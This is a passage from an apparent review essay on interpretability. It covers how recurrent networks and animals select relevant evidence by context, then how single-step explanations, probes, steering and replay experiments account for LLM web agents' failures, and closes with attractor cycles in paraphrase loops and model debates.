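If irrelevant evidence shows up along the second axis, as it does in A but not in B, it hasn't been completely blocked. Mante and colleagues argued in a similar way. But this test can't rule out that only the input changed. Suppose a network has the dynamics of B and receives (−1, 1) for an irrelevant pulse. Then s·i is still 0, though the irrelevant pulse has a length of 1.41, compared with 1 for the relevant one, so the irrelevant evidence would be clearly visible in the activity. Pagan and colleagues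 make the same point with an example in which the weaker of two inputs has the larger effect on the decision.

### Rats that perform equally well

Pagan and colleagues designed a task that let them measure the time course. Rats heard clicks for 1.3 seconds, at about 40 per second. Each click came from the left or the right and had a high or a low pitch. In one context the rats had to turn toward the side with more clicks, and in the other they had to turn right if most clicks were high and left if most were low. Each context lasted at least 30 trials. Most rats learned the task within two to five months, and after training they adjusted within four trials when the context switched.

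The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats. Most were in a region that rats need for this task, since switching it off with light impaired the performance of three other rats. As in the monkeys, irrelevant evidence remained visible in the neural activity, and the direction of the choice axis differed by an average of only 1.6 degrees between contexts.

Pagan and colleagues knew exactly when each click came, so they could estimate how a single click moved the state along the choice axis, and how this movement differed between contexts. The difference appeared almost immediately in some rats, as in network C, and built up gradually in others, as in A and B. The same rat could select location quickly and pitch slowly, or the reverse. All of these rats performed the task well.

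This variety leads to the prediction that in rats with a slow mechanism, relevance should matter less for late clicks than for early ones. If the choice depends on the decision at a certain moment, a click just before that moment has little time to affect the decision. In networks A and B, a relevant pulse moves the decision by only 0.5 if it arrives one step before the choice, and by 0.875 if it arrives three steps before. In C, the timing makes no difference.

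The recordings and the choices agreed with this prediction. Across seven rats and two kinds of evidence, the slope of the neural difference over time had a correlation of −0.73 with the slope of the behavioural one. (The sign is negative because one slope is measured forward from the click and the other toward the choice.) The researchers used clicks from the first half of each sound for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioural one, so noise in particular clicks can't explain the correlation. Fourteen points is a small sample, but the theory had predicted both the correlation and its direction.

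Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that the time course can't distinguish slow rats whose dynamics changed from those whose input changed indirectly. Recurrent dynamics too fast for their measurements to resolve would also look like a direct change of input. The experiment therefore shows that healthy, well-trained animals differ in how quickly they select evidence, but not where in the brain the selection happens.

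### What training finds

Pagan and colleagues also trained 1,000 recurrent networks on the task from random starting weights. Most ended up near the corner for changed dynamics, as the network of Mante and colleagues had. The researchers then used their equations to construct networks at other points in the triangle, including points that training rarely reached. These networks also performed the task, and their average trajectories resembled the animals' recordings about as closely as the trained networks' did.

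This weakens the original argument for changed dynamics. That mechanism became the leading hypothesis for the brain after a trained network that used it reproduced the monkeys' activity. But if networks with every possible mixture of mechanisms reproduce that activity, the match is not evidence for one mechanism over another. Qian and Pehlevan's penalised networks remembered a direction without the usual ring, which is another reason not to infer a mechanism from the results of ordinary training.

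The 2013 analysis also could not have detected a change of input in that network. A unit in such a network has a summed input x and a firing rate φ(x), where φ is a curve that flattens at its ends. A pulse adds the same amount to x in every context, but the context signal also shifts x, perhaps from a steep part of the curve to a flat one. If the slope is 1 in one context and 0.1 in the other, the same pulse changes the firing rate ten times as much in the first.

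Mante and colleagues described the network by its summed inputs. A pulse's direct effect on these sums is the same in every context, so they had to attribute any effect of context to the dynamics. Pagan and colleagues described the network by its firing rates, where part of the effect of context can appear as a changed input. Whether an effect counts as a change in input or in dynamics therefore depends partly on which variables a researcher picks. Firing rates seem the better choice, since they are what neurons pass on to one another. Even when described this way, most of the trained networks were near the corner for changed dynamics.

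Other ways of training lead to other solutions. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) trained 100 networks of each of six designs, which differed in the shape of φ (ReLU, sigmoid or tanh) and in whether each unit had to be purely excitatory or purely inhibitory. In the ReLU and sigmoid networks, the context signal inhibited the units that carried irrelevant evidence. In the tanh networks, it pushed those units so far up the curve that further input hardly changed their activity.

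The networks performed equally well on the stimuli used in training, but the two solutions implied different behaviour on stimuli outside that range, and simulations confirmed the difference. In the ReLU networks, for instance, irrelevant evidence began to influence the choice when it was stronger than anything in training. So standard training favours a small subset of the possible solutions, but a seemingly minor design decision can change which subset.

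### Fitting both explanations to the monkeys

If trained networks can't settle the question, a model fitted directly to the recordings might. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, returned to the monkey data with models of the form

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here u is the motion and colour evidence, B determines how it enters the dynamics, and A describes the recurrent dynamics. In one model only A could change with context, and in the other only B could. Each model was fitted to 35 of the 36 combinations of motion and colour evidence and tested on the remaining one, with each combination left out in turn.

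The two models did equally well. A model in which neither A nor B could change did much worse, so explaining the data requires some effect of context. A more flexible model, which did not require each state to follow from the last by a linear rule, did little or no better.

The model with changing inputs also shows that the change could be small. Irrelevant motion had to be about 38% weaker than relevant motion, and irrelevant colour about 22% weaker, with rotations of roughly 33 and 25 degrees respectively. Changes like these would be easy to miss in plots of the activity, but even a modest rotation can have a large effect. For example, an input at 60 degrees to the selection vector contributes half its length to the decision, and turning it 30 degrees further away reduces that contribution to zero without weakening the input.

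Weakening of this size is within the range that some studies of attention have reported in sensory areas. However, Mante and colleagues recorded from a motion-sensitive area in one of the same monkeys and found no consistent change in firing.

The researchers then applied both models to simulated activity from a trained network whose inputs were fixed by design. The wrong model fitted as well as the right one, though it showed some odd signs of fine-tuning, such as needing a very large number of dimensions. Neither model showed such signs on the monkey data. A good fit here is therefore not evidence for either mechanism.

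### Suppression in a latent circuit

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, make the strongest case for suppression of irrelevant evidence. They assume that the activity y of many units comes from a small hidden circuit with activity x:

y = Qx

dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)

The circuit has eight nodes: two for context, two for each kind of evidence and two for the choice. Fitting the circuit determines the connections among the nodes (w_rec), the connections from the inputs to the nodes (w_in), and the matrix Q, which maps each node onto many units of the network. The circuit must also produce the right choices.

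This circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in the activity of an artificial network of 50 units. In the circuit, each context node inhibited the nodes for the evidence irrelevant in that context. Langdon and Engel had fitted the circuit using only the network's activity, so they could check its connections against the network's actual weights. When projected through Q, the weights matched the connections with a correlation of 0.89.

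They also predicted that weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes would make the network sensitive to colour when it is supposed to judge motion. When they made the corresponding change to the full network's weights, the network made the predicted errors. They found the same suppression in all the main types of solution among 200 trained networks.

Their results also explain how irrelevant evidence can be decoded from the network without affecting its choice. A linear decoder, a kind of probe, found a direction in the network that carried motion evidence equally strongly in both contexts. But stimulating the network along this direction barely changed its choices. Equally strong stimulation along the circuit's own motion direction clearly shifted them, and the network suppressed irrelevant motion along that direction.

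Langdon and Engel then fitted the circuit to the monkey recordings and again found that irrelevant evidence was suppressed. Earlier analyses of the same recordings had found little suppression. One of them, *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020), reported that the prefrontal cortex encodes both relevant and irrelevant evidence. When Langdon and Engel removed the connections between the nodes, their model also showed less suppression, so the different conclusions come from the method. They favour the version with connections partly because irrelevant evidence was less suppressed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, as expected if suppression normally prevents mistakes.

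The result is less certain for monkeys than for artificial networks. The circuit's directions covered only 11% and 7% of the variance in the two monkeys' activity, and nobody stimulated the monkeys' brains along those directions. The error trials are good supporting evidence, but another problem on those trials, such as a weak context signal, could separately reduce suppression and cause mistakes.

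Langdon and Engel also found a selection vector that changed with context in their artificial networks, and they regard it as a local description of the same inhibitory circuit. Pagan and colleagues instead place an idealised version of the circuit at the corner for indirect input change. Their placement makes sense if the circuit is described by its firing rates. An inhibited sensory node doesn't respond to a pulse, while an active one responds and passes the evidence to a choice node, as in network B. If the circuit is described by its summed inputs, the pulse arrives equally in both contexts and the circuit looks more like A. So the disagreement may partly be about how to describe the circuit rather than how it works.

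### Whether there is a gate to find

A change of input is the easier case to decompose, because there is then a place between the stimulus and the decision where the same pulse has a different effect in each context. A researcher can look for this place, for instance in a sensory area or in the connections leading from it, and can test its role by disabling it and checking whether irrelevant evidence then affects the decision.

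Network A has no separate gate of this kind. The pulse arrives as (0, 1) in both contexts, so a record of the evidence at that moment would be identical. The recurrent dynamics then either carry the pulse into the decision or let it fade, and they also store the decision. An explanation would need a list of active features that includes the context signal, and a rule for how that signal changes the way the rest of the network's state evolves over the next few steps.

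Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, show that even changed dynamics can have parts. They built networks whose recurrent weights are a sum of a few simple pieces:

J = (m₁n₁ᵀ + m₂n₂ᵀ + …)/N

Each piece reads one number from the network's N units by taking a dot product with n, and writes it back along m. With a single piece, the recurrent connections can carry only the one number that n₁ reads. The weights in n₁ are fixed, so the selection vector can't change. Such a network can still do the task, but only by changing how strongly its units respond to a pulse.

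Changing the selection vector takes more pieces. In the three-piece network that Zhang and colleagues designed, evidence first goes to an intermediate variable and from there to the decision. If a network has both this route and a direct one, the total effect of a pulse is

direct link + (link to the intermediate variable × link from it to the decision)

Context changes the input if it acts on either of the first two links, and it changes the dynamics if it acts on the last. In network A, the simplest example, the second axis is the intermediate variable, and context sets c, the link from that variable to the decision, to 0.5 or 0. Someone who knew the right axes could therefore identify a single link that context switches on and off, but that link would be inside the deciding network, between two patterns of activity that may each involve every unit.

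Larger networks can have many intermediate variables and many such links. Across 3,892 networks trained with no limit on the number of pieces, changed dynamics accounted for more of the selection in networks with more complex recurrent weights (rank correlation 0.92). When a network has many of these links, context may alter each one slightly, and there may be no single link that acts as a gate.

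Finding that context changes the input doesn't prove that there is a gate outside the deciding network. In the one-piece networks, context changes the slopes of the deciding units themselves. Similarly, in the sentiment networks, "not" moved the network to a different state, which changed the effect of the next words. Researchers decomposing a network therefore need to know how many links context changes, and whether they can alter those links without disrupting the memory of the decision.

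### Perturbations that would decide

Zhang and colleagues constructed two networks with the same activity but different mechanisms, one with changed inputs and the other with changed dynamics. No analysis of recordings alone could tell these two apart. Researchers have to intervene to distinguish them, and the equation for s·i suggests which interventions to try.

The most direct test bypasses the stimulus and gives the deciding network the same push in both contexts. A push of (0, 1) would eventually move network A's decision by 1 in one context and by 0 in the other. It would move the decisions of B and C by 1 in both contexts, because their selection vectors never change. A push of (1, 0) wouldn't distinguish the networks, because it moves the decision by 1 in every case, so researchers would have to try several directions.

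In an animal, the push would also have to change firing by the same amount in each context. Stimulation adds current to neurons, and if context has changed how strongly they respond to current, equal stimulation produces unequal pushes. A network like B could then be mistaken for one like A. Researchers could avoid this by measuring how much each stimulation changes firing and comparing only pushes of equal size.

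Soldado-Magraner and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a comparison between contexts. They simulated a brief push to the activity shortly after the dots appeared, along each of the 20 directions in which the recorded activity varied most. In the model with changing dynamics, pushes along several of these directions grew for a while before fading. This happened because the model's dynamics were strongly non-normal, as in the earlier two-number example, where a displacement first grew tenfold. In the model with changing inputs, the pushes decayed without growing first. The contrast held across 100 fits of each model, and a model in which both could change fell in between. Briefly switching off the motion or colour in the stimulus would be much easier, but the models' predictions for it differed only slightly.

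This second test depends more heavily on the fitted models, because the equation for s·i does not require a network with changed dynamics to amplify a push, or prevent one with changed inputs from doing so. If the pushes grew in a real monkey, that would favour changed dynamics only among the models fitted so far. By contrast, if the same push had a different final effect in the two contexts, that would show directly that the selection vector had changed.

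Researchers can already run the direct test in an artificial network, because they can add any push to the activations and let the network continue. If a push in any direction has the same final effect in both contexts, context must be changing the input, and researchers can use the time course of a relevant pulse's effect to tell whether that change is direct or indirect. If the final effect differs between contexts, the next step is to weaken individual links between patterns of activity, as Langdon and Engel did, and count how many must be weakened before irrelevant evidence influences the choice.

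## Whether explaining single steps explains an agent's whole run

The parts account implies that a researcher could explain the web agent's failed search on CarMax by explaining each action and then combining the explanations. This would leave out too much on the situated account, because the website helped determine what the agent had to decide at every step.

In one sense, explaining every step must explain the whole run. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and each step consists of the model's choice of an action, given its prompt, and the website's response. Anyone who could predict the probabilities of both exactly could calculate how often the agent would fail.

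But real explanations are approximate. If an explanation predicts 95% of an agent's actions and its mistakes are independent, it will predict every action in about 60% of ten-step runs and about 3% of 66-step runs. Some mistakes won't matter, since two links may lead to the same page. The disagreement is therefore about how accurate explanations of single steps can be, and whether they include enough of the surroundings for anyone to combine them.

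### Clicking on elements that don't exist

Aghzal and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on live websites and recorded 300 episodes with 2,071 actions. In 32.6% of these actions, the model chose a page element that was not on the list in its prompt, an error they call hallucination. Most often it tried to use elements named "Search", "Explore" or "Find", which fit what it was trying to do but did not exist on the page.

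To see how such an action forms, they used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into a predicted word as though that layer were the last. In the failed cases, the predictions from the later layers settled on words like "Search", often after passing through the Chinese word for it. The model seems to have represented the idea of searching without connecting it to the page. This describes the error well, but doesn't explain why the model makes it on one page and not on another.

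### Predicting and correcting the error

The model writes each action as a short structured text, and one field, the selector, identifies the page element. Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish invented selectors from valid ones. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.80. Given one random action with an invented selector and one with a valid selector, the probe scores the invented one higher 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Probes at later positions did better.

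They then steered the model along the probes' directions. They counted an error as fixed if the model now chose an element on the list, and a valid action as broken if it no longer did. The table gives the best results for each position, along with two other tests:

| Intervention | Errors fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Steering at the start of the selector field | 85.4% | 7.0% |
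| Steering at the start of the selector's value | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Steering at the start of the selector field, with a reformatted action list | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Changing chosen attention heads and MLP blocks | 8.9% | 2.4% |

The best steering would reduce the share of invented actions from 32.6% to about 9.5%. Out of 1,000 actions, it would correct about 278 of the 326 invented ones and make about 47 of the 674 valid ones invalid.

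This is a strong causal effect, but only on single actions. A fixed action can still be a bad choice, and its later effects appear only if the website can respond to it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) changed the activations of models playing games with one another and let the rest of the game play out again after each change. Aghzal and colleagues report no such test, so we don't know whether steering would have helped the agent find the car.

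The reformatted list contained the same elements, but as a numbered list instead of JSON. The test sets were small. The reported fix rates all match fractions of 41 in the original format and of 31 in the new one, which suggests that steering fixed 35 of 41 errors before the change and 18 of 31 after it. Still, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The direction apparently mixes the tendency to invent elements with the layout of the prompt, much as the unfiltered steering vectors in Xenos and colleagues' work mixed a concept with a topic. A company that changed the layout of its agent's prompt might have to find the direction again.

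### Too many components and more than one source

Methods for finding circuits assume localizability, meaning that the same few components and input positions are responsible for a behaviour in every example. Aghzal and colleagues tested this for components by amplifying each MLP block tenfold and adding noise to each attention head, one at a time, on actions that were originally valid. These changes did not reproduce the error they wanted to explain. Some made the model invent selectors, but these were garbage like "VA R-1000000000", whereas the natural errors were plausible names like "Search make, model, or keyword".

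The best of dozens of combinations tested tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of three MLP blocks. It fixed 8.9% of errors. Using the ten heads that had mattered most individually fixed only 4.4%.

Finding the responsible part of the prompt was no easier. In cases where the model wrote "Search", the researchers added noise to one part of the prompt at a time. The probability of "Search" was 0.67 after they corrupted the task description and 0.33 after they corrupted the action list, so the list clearly matters. But it is still unknown which property of the list leads the model to invent a search box, whereas with the Louvre and the Colosseum, a researcher knows exactly what to swap.

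In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same selector value in an earlier action. When the researchers corrupted the action list in these cases, the model could recover the value from its action history. The same test can therefore make the list look essential at one step and unnecessary at another. An agent with a longer memory would presumably keep more copies of what it needs, so this problem should get worse in longer runs.

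These results are weaker evidence against the parts account than they first appear. Steering at one layer and one position fixed most of the errors, so a single direction can control the behaviour even though no small group of heads and MLP blocks does. Bushnaq and colleagues found that attention subcomponents usually span several heads, so whole heads may be the wrong parts to study. We still lack an explanation of how the rest of the network sets that direction.

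A dictionary of features might have provided better parts. Aghzal and colleagues tried a ready-made SAE with 131,072 features, but the ten features that differed most between invented and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. This is weak evidence that no suitable feature exists, because they applied the SAE only at the last layer and it was trained on text rather than on agents' runs. They also interpreted each feature by the words it promotes, which could miss a feature for something like "the plan no longer fits the page".

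The difficulty also arises in environments simpler than websites. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in a small grid world where the prompt shows the whole map. Probes recovered a rough map from the activations, including the positions of the agent and the goal. But copying one layer's activations between matched runs never changed the action in 456 attempts, possibly because the model could read the same information from other positions in the prompt, as the web agent could from its history.

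### Two runs that are hard to compare

Activation patching assumes that steps share a baseline, which Aghzal and colleagues call stationarity. They tried to create suitable pairs of runs by removing the agent's valid choice from the list of actions and running the agent again. They wanted the agent to invent an element in response, so that each pair would contain a valid and an invented action with nearly identical prompts, but it did so in only 38% of cases.

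The runs then diverged quickly. At the next step, the original and altered agents chose the same action in 28% of pairs. The word overlap between their pages (the number of words on both pages divided by the number on at least one) was 0.52.

Some of this divergence follows from the design, because removing the agent's original choice forced it to do something else, which often led to a different page. Aghzal and colleagues also don't report how far two unaltered runs would drift apart on a live website. In the 38% of pairs that did produce the error, the prompts differ in a single entry, so patching should be possible at that first step. The comparison becomes unusable only from the second step on, but explaining the whole run would require it at those later steps.

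### The moment of decision

The remaining assumption, temporal locality, is that a decision is made at one moment, when its output appears. The probe at the end of the prompt detected likely errors before the model began to write, which contradicts a strict version of this assumption. But the end of the prompt and the invented selector belong to the same action, with little more than a one-sentence "thought" between them, so the probe doesn't show that the agent committed itself two or three actions earlier. The probe may not have detected a commitment at all, because it could have learned to recognise pages on which the model tends to fail. Steering at the end of the prompt fixed only half as many errors as steering at the selector, so the decision may still have been largely open when the prompt ended.

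Annotated runs give better evidence that failures start early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the median fault entered 18% of the way through a run. In 37 of 88 runs from one collection, the fault came before the step human annotators had labelled decisive. In 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed.

Yet failure is hard to predict early in a run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examined research agents in runs of at least 11 steps and found that measures of a model's uncertainty predicted failure only weakly until 80–90% of the run was over. Perhaps early mistakes are common and agents often recover from them. If so, explaining a failure would require explaining both why the agent made its mistake and why it didn't recover.

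### Labelling every step

Some researchers have built methods for whole runs from the start. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, label each step according to whether the agent is heading for success. They tested Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, after fine-tuning it on expert runs in two text simulators, ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores). Their method has three stages:

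1. From each step t, let the agent finish the task several times and average the final rewards. This gives a step reward r(t) between 0 and 1.
2. Compare r(t) with the rewards of calibration steps that already count as successful or failing. This gives two p-values. One is roughly the share of successful steps with a reward as low as r(t), and the other is roughly the share of failing steps with a reward as high. A step counts as failing if the first is below 0.1 and the second is not, and as successful in the opposite case.
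3. Train linear probes to predict these labels from the model's activations.

Suppose r(t) is 0.3. If 4 of 99 successful calibration steps have a reward that low, the first p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. If 40 of 99 failing steps have a reward that high, the second is 0.41, so the step counts as failing. This technique, conformal prediction, limits each kind of labelling error to 10%, but only if new steps come from the same distribution as the calibration steps. That would not be true for an agent on an unfamiliar website.

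The probes' accuracy was between 83% and 100% on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task. It was mostly between 73% and 100% on new kinds, and between 60% and 95% in ALFWorld. All the ALFWorld figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests there were only about 20 test cases per step.

To test causation, Kaur and colleagues steered the ScienceWorld agent toward success once, at the third step. This raised its score by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% to 6.8% for three established ways of improving an agent. The directions predict success, but there is little evidence that they cause it.

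Comparing successive step rewards would locate a damaging action, though Kaur and colleagues don't use the rewards this way. If the average reward is 0.8 before an action and 0.2 after it, and the simulator responds predictably, then the action lowered the agent's expected reward by 0.6 compared with what it would usually have done. The comparison wouldn't identify the computation that produced the action.

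### Reading the record of a run

Chaduvula and colleagues leave the network closed and examine the record of what the agent did. They gave GPT-5 the logs of complete runs and asked it to check six rules, such as whether the agent kept consistent track of the state of its task. On 50 airline customer-service tasks with the model o4-mini, GPT-5 found inconsistent state tracking in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, and the others 73.5%. (These rates fit 19 failures and 31 successes, although the paper's own count is 22 and 28.)

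Losing track of the state may well cause a run to fail, but a hard task could also cause both the lost state and the failure. The same analysis found incorrect tool use in 45.2% of successful runs and 31.6% of failed ones, which doesn't show that misusing tools helps. On a second benchmark of 33 web tasks, only two runs with GPT-4.1 succeeded, so comparisons between success and failure mean very little. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly supports correlational conclusions.

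### The argument for explaining the system

In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that better explanations of components will never be enough to explain an agent's whole run. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. In their main example, an error in perception at step t constrains the agent's reasoning at t+2, affects its choice of tool at t+4 and causes a visible failure at t+7, so explaining the action at t+7 would not explain the failure. They add that explanations of different components come in incompatible forms, such as a map of important pixels and a log of tool calls. They conclude that some failures can't be reduced to the sum of component explanations.

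But their example is a chain of single-step effects. A researcher who could show how the error at step t changed the reasoning at t+2, and so on to t+7, would have explained the failure step by step. The example is an argument against studying only the last step, or each step in isolation. Decomposition also allows for interactions between the parts, so "sum" is too narrow a standard for it.

Zhu and colleagues make a stronger case against SHAP, which gives each part credit for what it adds, averaged over all possible combinations of the other parts. If an agent needs perception, planning and tool use to succeed, SHAP gives each of the three modules a third of the credit, whichever one made the mistake.

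Steps are easier to treat this way than modules, because a researcher can replace a step instead of removing it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) draws a new action from the same model at a chosen step, continues the run and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It uses the mathematics behind SHAP to divide the credit between steps that interact. So far, it has been validated only on synthetic cases with known answers.

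### Replacing one action

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested causes of failure in longer runs. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, in which they can restore any earlier state exactly. A second model reads a failed run and replaces one action, and the original agent then continues alone five separate times from that point. In the control condition, they keep the agent's original action at that step.

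The study used 62 failed runs with an average of 66 steps. The best of 13 diagnosing models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control, and all 13 models failed on the same five runs. The control was important because repeating the agent's own action at a random step led to success in 27.7% of continuations.

So changing a single step can often fix a failure that unfolds over dozens of steps, which is encouraging for step-by-step explanation. But Canale and Soulis caution that the step where a repair works need not be where the failure began. Correcting an email at the end might fix a run that went wrong when the agent skipped a document near the beginning. They also selected failures that the agents repeated reliably, which may be easier to repair than occasional ones. Because the test doesn't examine the network's internals, it identifies an action worth changing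 without explaining why the model chose it.

### One small model and older tools

A defender of the parts account can reply that Aghzal and colleagues studied one small model, well behind current ones, with a limited set of tools that did not include attribution graphs, parameter decomposition or an SAE trained on agents' runs. Such SAEs are starting to appear. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains them on activations from robot-control models while the robots perform tasks, looks for features that match key moments in the robot's movement, and tests those features by intervening during the run.

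This reply seems right, though limited. The web study shows that several standard tools did not explain one agent, and it concludes that agents need new methods, not that explanation is impossible. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that coding agents and other tool-using agents pose the same difficulties, but they base this on earlier studies of failures, not on new tests of activations.

Still, newer tools have not yet succeeded where the older ones failed. Parameter decomposition has been applied only to a small model, with a context so short that many web pages would each fill it. Larger models might not be easier to explain, since Lampinen and colleagues' factuality probe was least stable in the largest model they tested.

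### Matched runs that differ in one event

A better test would use an environment that researchers can reset, with runs that are identical up to one chosen event. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, came close with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Their agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Sometimes it received a message that a file's lock had changed, without being told whether the file was now locked, so it had to work this out from its history.

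Researchers compared pairs of prompts with the same history, in which only one contained an additional announcement. They measured how far the agent's next command followed the new lock state, on a scale where 0 means no net response and 1 means a perfect one. When the agents answered directly, with short notes from earlier turns in the prompt, the scores were 0.07 and 0.11. When they reasoned in writing first, the scores were 0.33 and 0.31. The agents also acted on reasoning that the researchers had copied from a history with a different lock value, even when it contradicted their own. So for an agent that reasons before acting, an explanation of the action has to include the text it has just written. But this experiment measured only the next command, not the rest of the run.

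An environment may not reset exactly if its saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a simulator whose tools sometimes fail at random. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time, because the saved states left out the position of the random number generator. Restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have hidden the problem. Once the researchers also saved the generator's position, all 24 continuations matched the original.

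Pakhomov and Nijkamp also separate the effect of an agent's memory of an event from the event's total effect. Suppose the CarMax agent opened the wrong page with its second action. Editing the record of that action just before the seventh action would have no effect, because the prompt no longer contains that record. To measure the total effect, researchers would have to restart the run from before the second action.

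An experiment on the failed search could combine these methods:

1. Build a copy of a car dealer's website and save its state just before the agent's second action.
2. Continue the run many times in two versions, which differ only in whether the next page has a search box. Record how often the agent later tries to use a search box on pages without one.
3. Compare the two versions' activations at the first changed page, where the prompts still match in everything else, and use patching and steering to explain how the search box affects the next action. For later steps, make both versions take the same actions so that their prompts stay comparable.
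4. Use only these single-step explanations and the website's rules to simulate complete runs, and compare the simulated error rates with the real ones.

Arghal and colleagues' result suggests that patching one layer at a time may find nothing even in matched runs, so the third stage might have to change several layers or positions together.

Suppose the agent invents a search box in 60% of the runs where it has already seen a real one and in 20% of the others. If the simulation produces about the same gap, then explanations of single steps, together with the website's rules, do explain the run. If it doesn't, the researchers could add detail to the explanations until it does. Exact predictions of every step must give the right answer for the run, so the test is useful for showing how much detail the explanations need. If a few features per step are enough, the parts account passes. But if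 the explanations have to become nearly as complicated as the network, and this happens again with larger models and newer tools, defenders of the parts account could no longer blame one small model or an old SAE.

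## Whether attractors predict where long conversations and loops end up

Even if researchers can't explain a long run from its parts, they might be able to predict where it will end. A marble dropped into a bowl will come to rest at the bottom, and we know this without following its path. If conversations worked like this, the dynamical account would be useful for language models because it could forecast a long run from the text alone. Researchers have looked for such end states in loops that rewrite a single sentence, in debates, and in open-ended conversations.

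### Paraphrases that alternate

In the simplest loop, a model paraphrases a text, then paraphrases the result, and so on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, ran this loop for 15 rounds on 1,000 English sentences. In each round, the model produced ten candidates and the most probable one became the next input. The wording alternated between two versions instead of moving steadily further from the original. In one example, a Senate procedure was called a "safeguard" in rounds 7 and 9 and a "protection" in round 8.

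To measure this, they compared each text with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is the edit distance, which counts the small changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A τ of 0.86 means that texts two rounds apart differed by 14% on average. Text that had stopped changing would score 1, so a high τ alone doesn't establish a cycle. Better evidence is that texts from even-numbered rounds resembled one another more than they resembled those from the odd-numbered rounds between them.

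The cycle persisted despite several attempts to break it. It continued when Wang and colleagues chose one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they alternated among four models. A prompt for more varied grammar and syntax lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67. Sampling more randomly made the texts differ more, but they still alternated until they became nonsense.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to invertibility. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so a model with strong preferences can easily return to A. A paraphrase also has to differ from its input, which rules out a cycle of length one. When they also gave the model the previous text and required the new one to differ from both, the cycle had a length of three, the shortest this rule allows.

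The procedure probably strengthens the effect, because always keeping the most probable of ten candidates makes the loop almost deterministic. Choosing a candidate at random reduced the periodicity.

### Loops that settle and loops that wander

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, describes all such loops by one equation:

a(t+1) = F(a(t))

Here a(t) is the current text, and F inserts it into a fixed prompt and runs the model. Tacheny distinguishes three regimes. A contractive loop eventually stays in one region of meaning, an oscillatory loop moves among several regions, and an exploratory loop never settles.

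Tacheny located these regions by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looking for clusters. Successive texts in a cluster must have a similarity of at least 0.8, and all must lie within a chosen distance of the cluster's centre. Tacheny allowed up to two violations in a row.

Tacheny tested two prompts on one 8-billion-parameter model. Both runs started from the same sentence about music connecting people and lasted 50 steps. The first prompt asked for a slightly more natural version with the same meaning. The similarity between successive sentences was between 0.82 and 0.95, and the run formed two clusters, one up to step 18 and one from step 21 onward. The second prompt asked the model to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Similarities mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.6, and no cluster formed. The paraphrasing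 loop was therefore contractive and the negation loop was exploratory, while neither was oscillatory.

This may be compatible with the cycles that Wang and colleagues found, despite the apparent contradiction, because Tacheny measured meaning while they measured wording, and two wordings of one idea belong to the same cluster. The sentences that Tacheny prints also alternate at first. From step 3 to step 13, music "bridges cultural divides" (in one form or another) at odd steps and "transcends cultural boundaries" at even steps. The pattern breaks at step 14, returns from step 18 to step 24 with odd and even swapped, and then fades. This is only one phrase in one run, but it suggests that both studies observed the same behaviour at different levels of detail.

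A lack of invertibility may also explain why negation didn't oscillate. Negating a sentence twice should restore its meaning, but this prompt also asked for a summary and an abstract formulation, which lose details that the next step can't recover.

The number of clusters depends on the chosen distance. The paraphrasing run had five clusters with the strictest of three settings and one with the loosest, so predicting that it will end in "the attractor" is meaningful only if the setting is fixed beforehand. The content also kept changing slowly. The first sentence has 11 words and mentions generations, while the last has 27 and mentions time zones.

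### Debates between two models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between models on 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty. A model debated either a copy of itself (self-play) or a different model (mixed play). They embedded each message and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the result reflected how a model argued more than what it was arguing about.

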